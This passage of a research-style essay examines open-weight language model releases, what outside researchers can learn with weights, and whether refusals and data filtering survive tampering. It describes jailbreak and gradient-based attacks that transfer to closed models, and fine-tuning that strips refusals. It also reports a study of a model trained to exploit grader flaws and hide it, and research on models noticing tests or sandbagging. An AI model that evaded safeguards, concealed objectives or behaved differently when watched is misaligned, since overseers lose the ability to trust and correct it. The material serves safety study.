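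Finally, Leahy called language models a "Photoshop for text". He argued that troll farms and recommendation algorithms were already doing more to mislead the public, and that companies that put a model behind a paid API could claim to have made the world safer without giving anything up.

The second argument proved right for large companies but not for everyone else. Huawei and the South Korean company Naver had models of GPT-3's size by spring 2021, within a year of the paper. The essay also claims that if volunteers with donated computers can build such a model, almost anyone can. But the largest model EleutherAI's volunteers built had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3, and nobody offered a model of GPT-3's size for unrestricted download until July 2022. Withholding GPT-3's weights therefore delayed access to such a model by about two years for people without a large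 company's resources. Whether that delay prevented any harm depends on the assumption about the most dangerous 1%, for which the essay gives no evidence.

Leahy has since become much more cautious. Conjecture, the AI safety company he founded in 2022, chose to keep its models unpublished by default and decide on exceptions case by case. He is now US director of ControlAI, which campaigns to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI. Critics have accused him of moving from one extreme to the other without new evidence, but his position has changed less than it appears. Conjecture still defended the EleutherAI releases, arguing that the danger came from people knowing that such models were possible. The 2021 essay justified publishing copies of a model that already existed, and that reasoning does not justify publishing the most capable model in the world.

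### OPT, BLOOM and Galactica

Developers tried different compromises in three releases in 2022. In May, Meta published OPT, a family of models built to match GPT-3. Anyone could download the smaller ones, but Meta gave the weights of OPT-175B only to researchers who applied, for non-commercial use. Meta's main concern was offensive text. In the company's own tests, OPT-175B produced toxic language more readily than comparable models, and Meta judged it too early for commercial use.

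Meta also published its engineers' daily logbook of the training run. Over about two months on 992 GPUs, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts. The logbook gave outsiders practical knowledge that papers usually leave out and that they could not get from the weights. It also suggests that building a model like GPT-3, even after knowing it was possible, was harder than Leahy's essay implied.

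That July, BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers, released BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model trained on a French public supercomputer. Anyone could download it, but the licence banned certain uses, including spreading false information to harm others, giving medical advice and predicting who will commit a crime. Anyone who shared the model or a modified version had to impose the same bans. Such terms do little against people who act in secret or beyond the reach of the courts. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's later models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

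In November Meta put online a demonstration of Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers and textbooks, and presented it as a tool that could summarise research and write encyclopedia articles. Users quickly got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense, including an article on the history of bears in space and references to papers that did not exist. Scientists warned that it would pollute the literature, and Meta closed the demonstration after three days. The weights stayed available, so people with some skill could still use the model, but it was no longer open to anyone with a browser. If Clark is right about the importance of simple interfaces, closing the demonstration reduced casual misuse, but only briefly, because two weeks later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which also made up references.

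### The LLaMA leak

Meta used OPT's approach again in February 2023 for LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later, somebody posted them on the forum 4chan for anyone to download. Meta sent takedown notices, but copies kept circulating. Solaiman recounts a similar leak in 2022, when the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion planned to offer a hosted version before publishing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days.

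In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley warned Meta in a letter that the leak could lead to spam, fraud, malware and harassment. The leak's most visible result was a burst of experiments. Within days a programmer had the smaller models running on a laptop, and within a month academics had fine-tuned one into Vicuna, a free chatbot. Spam and fraud are harder to trace, because readers cannot tell from a message which model wrote it.

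Meta stopped trying to choose who got the weights when it released Llama 2 in July 2023. It allowed commercial use as well as research, but banned certain uses and required a special licence for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. It published versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, but held back one with 34 billion because it had not had time to test it thoroughly for harmful behaviour.

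### DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which puts almost no restrictions on use. R1 was about as good at mathematics and programming as o1, the closed reasoning model OpenAI had released in full the month before. Governments worried that DeepSeek would send users' data to China and that its chatbot's answers reflected Chinese censorship. Italy blocked the company's app, and Australia banned it from government devices.

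Both concerns apply much less to the weights. A copy on a user's own computer doesn't have to send anything to China, and in February the American company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on topics censored in China. People can also retrain the model to remove refusals that protect others. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, the AI safety researcher Casper describes R1 as the start of a "new normal" in which another highly capable open-weight model arrives every few weeks.

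Less than two weeks after R1 appeared, a member of the public asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about publishing weights. Altman replied that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history", but added that not all his colleagues agreed (Willison, 2025). OpenAI had always considered competition as well as safety. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, which became public in a lawsuit, Altman proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on home computers (quoted in Willison, 2026). He wanted to do so before the company behind Stable Diffusion did, to discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new competitors to raise money.

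OpenAI published two models called gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It had postponed them in July for more safety tests, in which it fine-tuned gpt-oss for malicious tasks. It concluded that the release would not add substantially to the danger from existing models. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan et al.) reports that people have since published hundreds of versions with the refusals removed. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests, so OpenAI could delay access to this level of ability only briefly. In 2026, Z.ai also postponed the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

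### What can these cases prove?

A harmless release is weak evidence that releasing a stronger model would also be harmless. GPT-2 could not write a working attack on a web browser, so nobody could misuse it for that, however widely its weights spread. The newest models can do things that no model in these cases could.

The missing floods of fake news are better evidence about models of GPT-2's level, but how much better depends on whether anyone would have noticed the harm. Suppose that before a release you think it equally likely that serious misuse will or will not follow. Afterwards nobody reports any. If observers would have caught it 90% of the time, the chance that it happened anyway falls from 50% to 9%:

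0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.09

If there was a 50% chance that someone had misused a released model, and investigators who would have caught misuse only 10% of the time found none, the chance falls only to 47%. Özcan and colleagues warn against treating the absence of catastrophic misuse as evidence of safety. Their warning is too strong for disasters that everyone would notice, but about right for fraud or propaganda, where the perpetrator's tools usually stay hidden.

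Counting reported incidents also favours open models unfairly. OpenAI found the AI Dungeon stories because it could monitor its own service, while nobody monitors a model on a private computer. But the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that tracks child abuse imagery, found that offenders prefer open image generators because they work offline and without moderation, according to Casper. Casper also counted some 7,000 models on Hugging Face that are labelled as having had their safeguards removed. This count shows that safeguards are easy to remove, but it doesn't measure what people then do with the models.

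No one can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had published GPT-2 at once, or if DeepSeek had kept R1 closed. But withholding kept GPT-2's level of ability from the public for about six months, GPT-3's for two years, and o1's for only weeks. Such a delay is useful only if somebody uses it to prepare. OpenAI spent part of GPT-2's nine-month staged release working on its detector, and by the end still considered it too inaccurate to use on its own.

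## What can outsiders learn from the weights that an API does not show?

EleutherAI's first argument for publishing weights was that some safety research is impossible without them. An API is enough to learn how a model answers a set of questions, but researchers need the weights to examine the calculation behind an answer, to retrain the model freely, or to be sure they can run the same model in five years. To find out which text a model learned something from, they also need the training data.

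### What each level of access allows

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) define black-box access as letting a tester only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access means full access to the weights and everything the model computes with them. Grey-box access lies in between, for example when an API also reports token probabilities. "Outside-the-box" access means access to information about how the developer built the model, including its training data.

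| Task | Text output only | API with probabilities or fine-tuning | Weights | Weights and training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score a model on a test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and check whether the test was in the data |
| Find prompts that defeat its refusals | By trial and error | With probabilities as a guide | With gradients as a guide | With gradients as a guide |
| Retrain it to look for hidden abilities | No | Only in ways the provider allows | Yes | Yes |
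| Read and alter its internal activations | No | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Repeat an experiment years later | While the provider still offers the model | While the provider still offers the model | Yes | Yes |
| Test it without the provider's filters | Only with the provider's help | Only with the provider's help | Yes | Yes |
| Trace a behaviour to training text | No | No | Only by inference | Yes |

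Gradients show how a small change to each number in a calculation would change the result. A program can use them to work out which changes to a prompt bring a model closer to answering a forbidden question, instead of trying prompts blindly.

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts what researchers do with language models into eight uses. Five require the weights, including compressing a model, merging it with another and continuing its pretraining on new text. Fine-tuning and examining a model's internals mostly require them too, because APIs offer only limited versions of both. Prompting is the only use that doesn't require the weights. In 135 papers on closed models, researchers did almost nothing except prompt. None of the papers on GPT-4 or Claude 3 fine-tuned those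 models, and the team found eight that fine-tuned GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 only by searching specifically for them. Commercial fine-tuning services also disclose little about how they change a model, which makes the results hard to interpret.

### Why answers alone can mislead

A tester with only an API can prove that a failure exists by finding a prompt that triggers it, but cannot prove that no such prompt exists, because there are far too many to try. Casper and colleagues argue that access to the weights can also provide evidence that a failure is absent.

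Their example is an auditor who suspects that a model panders to users' politics. With an API, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for flattery. With the weights, the auditor can train a simple classifier to guess from the model's internal calculations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can tell, the model probably isn't treating the two groups differently. But a classifier will usually succeed, because a model that can remember what a user said must store it somewhere, and that success doesn't show that the model panders.

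*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, compared different levels of access to a model. They trained a version of Claude to exploit flaws in reward models, the automatic graders used in reinforcement learning, and to conceal that it did so. One invented flaw was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams who did not know about this training then investigated the model. The three teams with the weights and the training data discovered the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not.

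This supports Casper and colleagues' argument, but a single team's failure may have been bad luck. The successful teams also had the weights and the data, and searching the data gave them strong clues. The exercise therefore doesn't show how they would have done with the weights alone, which is the position of anyone who downloads Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box tests as the minimum for any audit, partly because they show how the system behaves in practice. An auditor who wants to know whether a bank's chatbot turns away certain customers should test the chatbot, including its filters and instructions. Examining the weights helps more with finding rare failures that ordinary testing is unlikely to trigger, and with finding the cause of a known failure.

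### Reading and altering activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes at each of its layers, or successive stages of calculation, as it processes a text. They change from one text to the next, while the weights stay the same. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) uses activations to study whether models notice that they are being tested. Earlier reports had used different measures, some based on models' internal calculations and others on what the models wrote, and the paper examines whether these measures agree.

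The team studied six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They took 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study, each with one version along the lines of "You are talking to a real user" and another along the lines of "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At each layer, they subtracted the second version's activations from the first's and averaged the differences over all the pairs. The result, v, is a direction that points from "test" towards "real use". They then scored other prompts by how far their activations, a, lie in that direction:

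score = a · v/‖v‖

If a layer had only two activations and the average difference was (3, 4), the length ‖v‖ would be 5 and the direction (0.6, 0.8). A prompt with activations (2, 1) would score 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The arithmetic is the same for real layers, which have thousands of activations.

The researchers applied this score to 100 messages from real users and 100 questions from an honesty benchmark, and repeated the test with ten different samples. At each model's best layer, a real message scored higher than a test question more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

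The models' written answers showed almost none of this. Each model answered 1,000 benchmark questions three times, and GPT-5.4 graded the answers from 0 (no sign that the model knew it was being tested) to 3 (the model adapted its strategy to the test). Between 93.9% and 99.8% of the answers scored 0, so someone reading only the text would conclude that these models rarely notice a test.

The team tested whether the direction affects behaviour by steering four models, which means adding the direction to their activations as the models generated text. Steering towards "test" raised the average grade by 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending on the model.

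A score that separates two sets of prompts may reflect something other than testing, such as the differences in style and subject between benchmark questions and everyday messages. The 70% also comes from the best of many layers, some of which did worse than guessing. Prompts that scored as more test-like were hardly more likely to produce answers that mentioned a test. The steering results are better evidence that the direction is related to being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports a similar experiment on Llama 3.1 8B in which steering in random directions, as a control, reproduced none of the effects.

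That study also shows how far a model's answers and its activations can diverge. The researchers reworded questions that test a model's awareness of its own situation until the model did worse than guessing. A classifier trained on the activations for the original questions still told the reworded ones apart almost perfectly, so the rewording had not removed the information from the model.

### Checkpoints and training data

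A finished model doesn't show when in training it acquired a behaviour. The Allen Institute for AI, which develops the Olmo models, also publishes checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Heidari and colleagues used them to repeat their measurements on Olmo 3 after pretraining and after each of three stages of post-training.

The pretrained models already separated test questions from real messages, and did so better after training on example conversations. After that stage, the direction separating them barely changed. Written answers showing signs of awareness of being tested rose from 0.9% in the pretrained 32-billion-parameter model to 6.1% in the final reasoning version. A developer who wants to reduce this behaviour would probably need to change more than post-training, because the distinction comes from pretraining.

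With a model's checkpoints and training data, researchers can see when something changed during training and sometimes why. EleutherAI built its Pythia models for this kind of research. *Pythia* (Biderman et al., 2023) describes 16 models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on public text in the same order, with 154 checkpoints for each. A researcher can look up exactly which text a model had been trained on by any checkpoint.

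The team used this to test whether pronouns in the training text cause gender stereotypes. They retrained the model from a checkpoint near the end of training, with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones in the remaining text. The retrained models gave less stereotyped answers on tests of gender bias. Because the rest of the text and its order stayed the same, the pronouns are the likely cause. With only the weights, the researchers could have measured the bias but not run this experiment.

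The researchers also gave models the beginnings of passages from the training data and checked whether the models continued them word for word. A passage's position in training made little difference to whether the models memorised it, so a developer can't keep private text from being memorised by putting it early in training.

None of the open models in Miller and colleagues' study came with its pretraining data, and the same is true of most powerful open models. Without that data, outsiders can learn less from these models about contamination, copyright or the origin of a dangerous ability. Casper and colleagues cite audits in which access to widely used training datasets revealed child abuse material that the datasets' creators had overlooked.

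### Repeating a result years later

Providers regularly retire closed models. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, measured the effect on language technology research. They collected 74,029 papers published since 2018 and compared the models those papers used with the providers' retirement notices as of June 2026. Of these papers, 20,575 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

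| Papers using closed models from the three companies | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Used at least one version that the provider has marked for retirement or retired | 14,723 | 71.6% |
| Used at least one version that is already shut down | 7,067 | 34.3% |
| Used only closed versions that are already shut down | 1,348 | 6.6% |

The last row is the best measure of complete loss, because many papers test several models and other researchers can still rerun part of the work. These figures are minimums because only 14% of the mentions of closed models gave an exact version, and many could not be matched to any dated release. A provider may also change a model without changing its name, so a repeated experiment can give a different result for reasons nobody outside the company can check.

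A researcher can store a weights file and rerun the model in ten years to check what it does. The results may vary slightly with the software, the hardware and the random choice of tokens, but the researcher can record or control all of these. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai helped to write, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that weights alone do not let anyone repeat the training. Outsiders who have only the weights therefore cannot check the developer's account of how it trained the model.

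*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) concludes that closed models are generally unsuitable for research that evaluates or compares models. This is too strong for evaluations, because hundreds of millions of people use closed models, and a careful test of one is useful even if nobody can repeat it after the model is retired. The objection is stronger for studies that use a closed model as a tool, for instance to classify historical documents, when an open one would be adequate.

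### Testing without the provider

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers in 2026. It did not need Z.ai's permission, and Z.ai could not see the questions, recognise the tester's account or change the model during the test. Sensitive questions, such as those about weapons, also stayed on government computers. These are strong reasons for an American agency testing a Chinese model not to use the developer's API.

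A tester who runs the weights also avoids any filters around the hosted service, and so can measure what the model itself can do. To test the American closed models in the same way, CAISI needed versions that ordinary customers can't get.

A model on the tester's own server may differ from the one customers use. CAISI had to infer which version Z.ai serves, and CAISI's tests did not cover any filters the hosted service may have. To find out how safe the hosted product is, a government has to test that product too.

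### How much safety research uses open models

The LessWrong post *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* examined papers and blog posts on AI safety published between 2019 and 2025. Among the 330 whose models could be identified and classified, 90% used at least one open model (64.2% used both open and closed models, and 25.8% used only open ones). Another 8.2% used only closed models through an API, and 1.8% used only a company's internal models.

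Many studies that use open models only prompt them, so they don't depend on having the weights. Findings that come from altering a model's internals are a better measure of how much research depends on weights. *Modelpedia* (2026), a catalogue of findings from papers at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, lists almost no findings of this kind for closed models.

The LessWrong post also estimates how often a safety result needed the most capable models of its time. An AI model classified 477 papers and posts and labelled only 13, or 2.7%, as needing them. The author labelled ten papers by hand and agreed with the model on only five, but none of the disagreements concerned whether a result needed a frontier model. The count leaves out unpublished work inside AI companies, where dependence on the newest models is probably most common. It also reflects what researchers were able to study,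 since people without access to a frontier model rarely publish results that require one.

Among the most cited papers, the share using both open and closed models rises to 72.0%, while the share using only open models falls to 12.9%. Researchers often use both so that they can develop a method on an open model and then check whether the result also appears in a stronger closed one.

Open models are common in other sciences too. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) found that 44.0% of the 2026 papers using a single family of models used an open one. Half of these used Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen's training data is not public, so the growth in open-weight research doesn't mean scientists are choosing models they can fully inspect.

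### What research on open models can miss

Most research on open models uses small ones. In Dong and colleagues' collection, the median open model had 8 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has 350 times as many and needs hardware that few university groups own. Groups can rent the hardware, but interpretability work takes many runs and often needs more memory than answering questions does. In practice, mainly companies, governments and a few well-funded laboratories can work with the weights of the strongest open models.

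What researchers find in an 8-billion-parameter model may not hold for a much stronger one. Heidari and colleagues saw large differences even among their six models. In Nvidia's Nemotron, the difference between tests and real use was clearest in the earliest layers and, by the main measure, faded to about chance in later layers. Closed models may differ further, and outsiders can't check because the developers publish neither the architecture nor the weights.

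Some findings from open models also apply to closed ones. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as attacks on open models. Researchers used an open model's gradients to find strings of apparent nonsense that defeated its refusals, then pasted the same strings into the closed models. Researchers can easily confirm this kind of transfer through an API because the attack either works or fails, but they can't use an API to confirm that a closed model stores a piece of information in the same way as an open one.

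### Researcher access to closed models

A developer can give selected outsiders more access without publishing the weights. When METR examined GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let it read the model's full written reasoning, which ordinary users can't see, and answered questions about how the model had been trained. METR estimated a time horizon of about two and a quarter hours and concluded that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. It would have had much less evidence for that conclusion without the reasoning.

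Such an audit also depends heavily on the developer. METR had no access to the weights, could not verify all of OpenAI's answers, and needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff before it could publish. Evaluators with access to outputs also can't always reach a conclusion. Heidari and colleagues describe a case, reported by Anthropic, in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often wrote that it was being tested.

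Casper and colleagues propose ways to give auditors much deeper access while the weights stay on the developer's computers:

- An auditor could send a program to the developer, which would run it on the model and return the results. The auditor could first develop the program on a mock version of the model.
- Auditors could work at the developer's offices in a secure room, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors visit nuclear sites.
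- Contracts and laws could require auditors to keep secrets and avoid conflicts of interest, as financial auditors must.

The remote option is the hardest to make safe, because someone who can request enough internal numbers may be able to reconstruct the weights. Secure rooms avoid much of this risk, but few people can use them. Under all these arrangements, the developer decides who gets access unless a law requires otherwise, and a company has little reason to invite its harshest critics.

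Researchers without an invitation can still test a closed model through its public service, but they risk losing their accounts or being sued, because providers' terms usually forbid trying to bypass safeguards. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre and colleagues, asked companies to promise not to sue or ban people who test models in good faith and responsibly report what they find. More than 100 researchers signed a letter in support.

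Researchers who test AI models have had only patchy legal protection in the United States. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main computer crime law. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing an account, and it doesn't clearly cover research on problems such as bias. In 2024 researchers asked for an exemption from the copyright law that forbids breaking digital locks. The government refused, mainly because it found that the obstacles were companies' terms and account bans rather than that law. Someone who has downloaded the weights faces far less of this risk because no provider can cut off their access, though the licence still applies.

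### Does wider inspection lead to better safeguards?

Many technology companies signed an open letter in July 2026 claiming that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a statement on 27 July that he doubted this was necessarily true and thought the opposite at least as likely. He wanted rigorous testing before release to settle such questions.

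Inspection improves safeguards only if someone finds a flaw, someone works out a remedy, and the remedy reaches the people who use the model. Open weights clearly help with finding flaws. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the release of DeepSeek R1 let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the frontier. The attacks that carried over to GPT-4 and Claude 2 show that inspecting open models can also expose weaknesses in closed ones, although attackers can use the same discoveries.

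In years of access to weights, researchers have so far learned much more about how safeguards fail than about how to make them last. Casper and O'Brien's team found little research on safety tools made specifically for open-weight models, where a safeguard has to survive changes to the weights.

Developers can deliver fixes more easily to users of closed models than to users of open ones. In April 2025 outside testers found that an update had made GPT-4o flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. A developer can publish a corrected version of an open model, but users have to choose to install it, and anyone who wants the flaw will keep the old version.

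Amodei is therefore right that wider inspection need not make a model safer. He has less support for suggesting that it is at least as likely to make the model less safe. His example is that biological weapons may be much quicker to make than defences against them. That is a reason to worry about releasing dangerous abilities, but it doesn't show that inspection weakens safeguards. Testing before release can't fully settle the matter either, because it can measure a model's abilities and how easily its safeguards can be removed, but not what thousands of outside researchers would discover after downloading it.

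## Can safeguards last once the weights are public?

Some safeguards work only while the developer runs the model, so they don't apply to downloaded copies. Trained refusals come with every copy, but anyone who has the weights can remove them cheaply. Deliberate gaps in a model's knowledge have lasted longest in tests so far, though researchers have studied them only in small models. A user can sometimes fill a gap by putting the missing facts in the prompt.

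### Safeguards around the model and inside it

| Safeguard | How it works | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | A separate program blocks dangerous requests and answers | Whoever runs a copy decides whether to use one |
| Monitoring | The provider looks for signs of misuse | The developer sees only what happens on its own service |
| Closing accounts | The provider cuts off a user | The user can run a copy instead |
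| Withdrawal | The provider replaces the model or stops offering it | Existing copies keep working |
| Trained refusals | Post-training teaches the model to decline some requests | They stay in the weights until someone removes them |
| Missing knowledge | The developer keeps dangerous material out of the training data | The gap stays until someone fills it |

The first four measures require control over access to the model, and UK AISI points out that nobody can apply them universally after a release. A company that hosts an open model for customers can still use them. Mistral, for example, has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight filter that checks text and images against rules written in plain language, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

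The safeguards of closed models are far from perfect. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's refusals on almost any subject, for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can at least fix these for all users at once.

### What GLM-5.2 refuses

CAISI tested how well GLM-5.2's refusals work before anyone tampers with them. It wrote 30 requests for help with computer attacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and used the most effective one. GLM-5.2 still refused most requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

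GLM-5.2 behaved very differently when nobody stated a bad purpose, refusing none of ten tasks from ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build browser attacks. An attacker can therefore get help by leaving out the reason for the request. This is hard to fix with refusals alone, because security staff give models the same tasks to test their own software.

In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI measured only whether the models answered and how much relevant detail they gave, not whether the answers were correct. As in its hijacking tests, only the American models had their providers' filters, so the comparison shows what users of each model can get, but is weaker evidence of which developer trained better refusals.

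GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology (knowledge that can serve both medicine and weapons) that SaferAI, a safety non-profit, gave it. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking tests on it. SaferAI's result for GLM-5.2 may differ from CAISI's first result because of how the tasks were worded, if SaferAI's tasks also did not state a malicious purpose. When CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3, its safeguards also failed to stop it from attempting to develop attacks.

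CAISI calls its results for GLM-5.2 a lower bound on misuse because it used only prompts, while people who have the weights can also remove the refusals. It did not test a version with the refusals removed. This hardly matters for the ten browser tasks, since the model refused none of them. It matters much more for the openly malicious requests, where a low rate of compliance is almost no evidence of what a modified copy would do.

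### Can training make refusals last?

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make refusals survive later changes to the weights. Some simulate tampering during training and teach the model to keep refusing despite it. Another method, circuit breaking, trains the model so that harmful requests disrupt its internal calculations and it cannot produce a useful answer.

Developers of these defences often report that the defences withstand thousands of steps (weight updates) of hostile fine-tuning. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper and colleagues found that in other teams' tests, even the best defences lasted only several hundred steps. The longer-lasting defences tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

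Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, compared such defences under the same conditions. They tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering and searched for the most damaging version of each. Five of the models were copies of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. An automatic grader scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. The researchers counted an attack only if the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by no more than 10%, because a model that complies but has lost its abilities is little use to an attacker.

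All 21 models, including the five defended ones, scored above 0.74 after the worst attack. The grader could not check whether the instructions would work in practice, so these scores are a better measure of lost refusals than of danger. A worst-case score also does not reflect how long an attacker has to search. It is a suitable measure for skilled attackers, who need only one method that works, but a defence that fails this test might still deter casual users.

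Post-training probably fails to provide lasting safeguards because it mostly changes how a model uses its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place. Users can even undo a defence by accident. One team took models protected by circuit breaking and fine-tuned them on ordinary encyclopedia text, and the protection quickly stopped working.

### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

Another defence is to prevent the model from learning the dangerous material at all. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained some on all the data and others on a version from which they had removed documents on dual-use biology.

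The filter first searched every document for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on risky biology. About 92% of the documents searched contained too few of these terms to need further checking. A small classifier was then used on the rest to identify, from their content, which to exclude. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged by the term search, about 8% of the main training set, including many harmless ones.

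To avoid handling dangerous information, the researchers measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, which asks multiple-choice questions about related but fairly harmless facts. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46% of these right, so they dropped questions that models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. They did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of other knowledge, common sense and reading.

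The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on text about the missing subjects. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best post-training defences did. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either.

This is still a modest barrier in absolute terms. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two GPUs, so computing costs would not stop a serious attacker. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good training text would be harder. WMDP's questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and collecting genuinely dangerous material would require experts. But O'Brien's team acknowledges that nobody knows how much material an attacker would need or how good it would have to be.

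### When the prompt contains the missing facts

Filtering fails more clearly when the user supplies the information. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models on 1,000 questions they made from the abstracts of biology papers. The models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract, because filtering had removed facts about biology but not the ability to answer questions about a text. A model with a search tool can find such texts by itself.

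Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models much worse at using the abstracts. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstracts.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can search for a paper can also read it, so the model adds little in such cases. This argument is convincing for a single fact in a readable abstract, but less so for a long project that draws on dozens of technical papers. Casper and colleagues note that human experts are better than novices at finding answers online. If the same is true of models, one that knows no virology would be a worse research assistant than one that does, even with a search tool. To their knowledge, nobody had tested this directly in large models.

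Filtering training data also seems to work for knowledge but not for general tendencies. Removing toxic text has not made models reliably harder to turn toxic, perhaps because insulting people or agreeing to a harmful request doesn't require rare facts. O'Brien's team also tried teaching models false information about biological threats, but this often raised the filtered models' scores, possibly because the false documents still made them familiar with the subject.

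### How much does the filter have to catch?

OpenAI had much less success with filtering. For gpt-oss it reused a filter from an earlier model, GPT-4o, and cut several biology datasets by about half. It then trained both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut in the same way, to stop refusing. The two did about equally well on biology. A likely reason is that the same facts appear in many documents, so a model that reads half of them still learns most of the facts. Comparing two different models is a rough test, but the result is a reason not to assume that any filter works because a thorough one did.

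A thorough filter also removes harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to reduce this loss by removing single tokens instead of whole documents. They tried to filter out medicine, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping the rest of biology. Their classifier used the words on both sides of each token, since "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. In the most effective version, they replaced medical tokens with a placeholder and did not train the model to predict them.

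Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, had the same loss on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the loss matched that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. The filtered models scored close to chance on medical exam questions. Their scores fell slightly in biology and did not fall noticeably in other subjects.

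Filtering had a greater effect on larger models, across a range from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. This is encouraging because the models of most concern are larger still. With enough fine-tuning on medical text, the largest filtered model could still catch up with an unfiltered one, but it needed 13 times as much text to do so as a model from which the researchers had tried to erase medical knowledge after training.

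Even so, a model with 1.8 billion parameters is less than a thousandth the size of Kimi K3. Medicine is also a broad field, while a developer worried about weapons would want to remove only a narrow part of biology. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has been less durable for narrow scientific topics.

### Keeping risky knowledge in separate modules

Filtering takes knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers. A developer could train one model with virology and another without, but each extra version requires another expensive training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between AE Studio and Anthropic, describes a way to get many versions from one run.

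They add small modules to each layer of the model, one for each sensitive subject. In their main experiment the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. If x is the input to this part of a layer, its output is:

output = core(x) + m₁E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + m₃E₃(x) + m₄E₄(x)

Each E is a module, and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The four values of m give 2⁴ = 16 possible versions of the model.

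When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module are both on. The module learns from every batch of this text, while the rest of the model learns from only about half of the batches, so knowledge of virology tends to collect in the module. During some of the training on general text, the program also turns on a random module, so that the core learns to work with or without one.

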